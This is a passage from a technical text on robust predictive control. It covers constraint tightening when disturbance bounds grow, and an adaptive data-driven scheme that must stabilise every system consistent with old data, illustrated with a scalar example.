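These replies work well together, since a minimum radius can protect the system while a detector gathers evidence of a larger change. But whenever the set grows again, a predictive controller may have no plan that meets its constraints. In the earlier example of constraint tightening, raising the disturbance bound from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the limit on the planned state from 0.75 to 0.5, so a planned state of 0.7 breaks the new limit. A designer therefore needs a backup plan that works for the larger set, and has to keep the system in states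 from which that plan can be carried out.

*An adaptive extension to robust data-driven predictive control under parametric uncertainty* (Sanchez, Fele and Limon, 2025) combines an old dataset, which covers the extreme values of the system's parameters, with a moving window of recent measurements. The controller minimises a bound on the cost only for systems compatible with the recent data, but it must stabilise every system compatible with the old data, so stability does not rely on the smaller set.

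In the scalar example, this kind of stability requirement does not worsen performance. The nominal gain of −0.660 keeps the system stable for every a between 0.65 and 1.45, so the controller can use it whenever recent data indicate that a is 1.05. If a then jumps to 1.45, the system remains stable, but the control cost is 53 per cent above the best possible until the recent data reflect the change. The requirement worsens performance substantially when the extremes are so far apart that only a sluggish or very forceful controller can stabilise the system at all of them. It protects only against conditions that the old data cover, so an engineer should record data under the heaviest loads and on the coldest days before letting the controller adapt.
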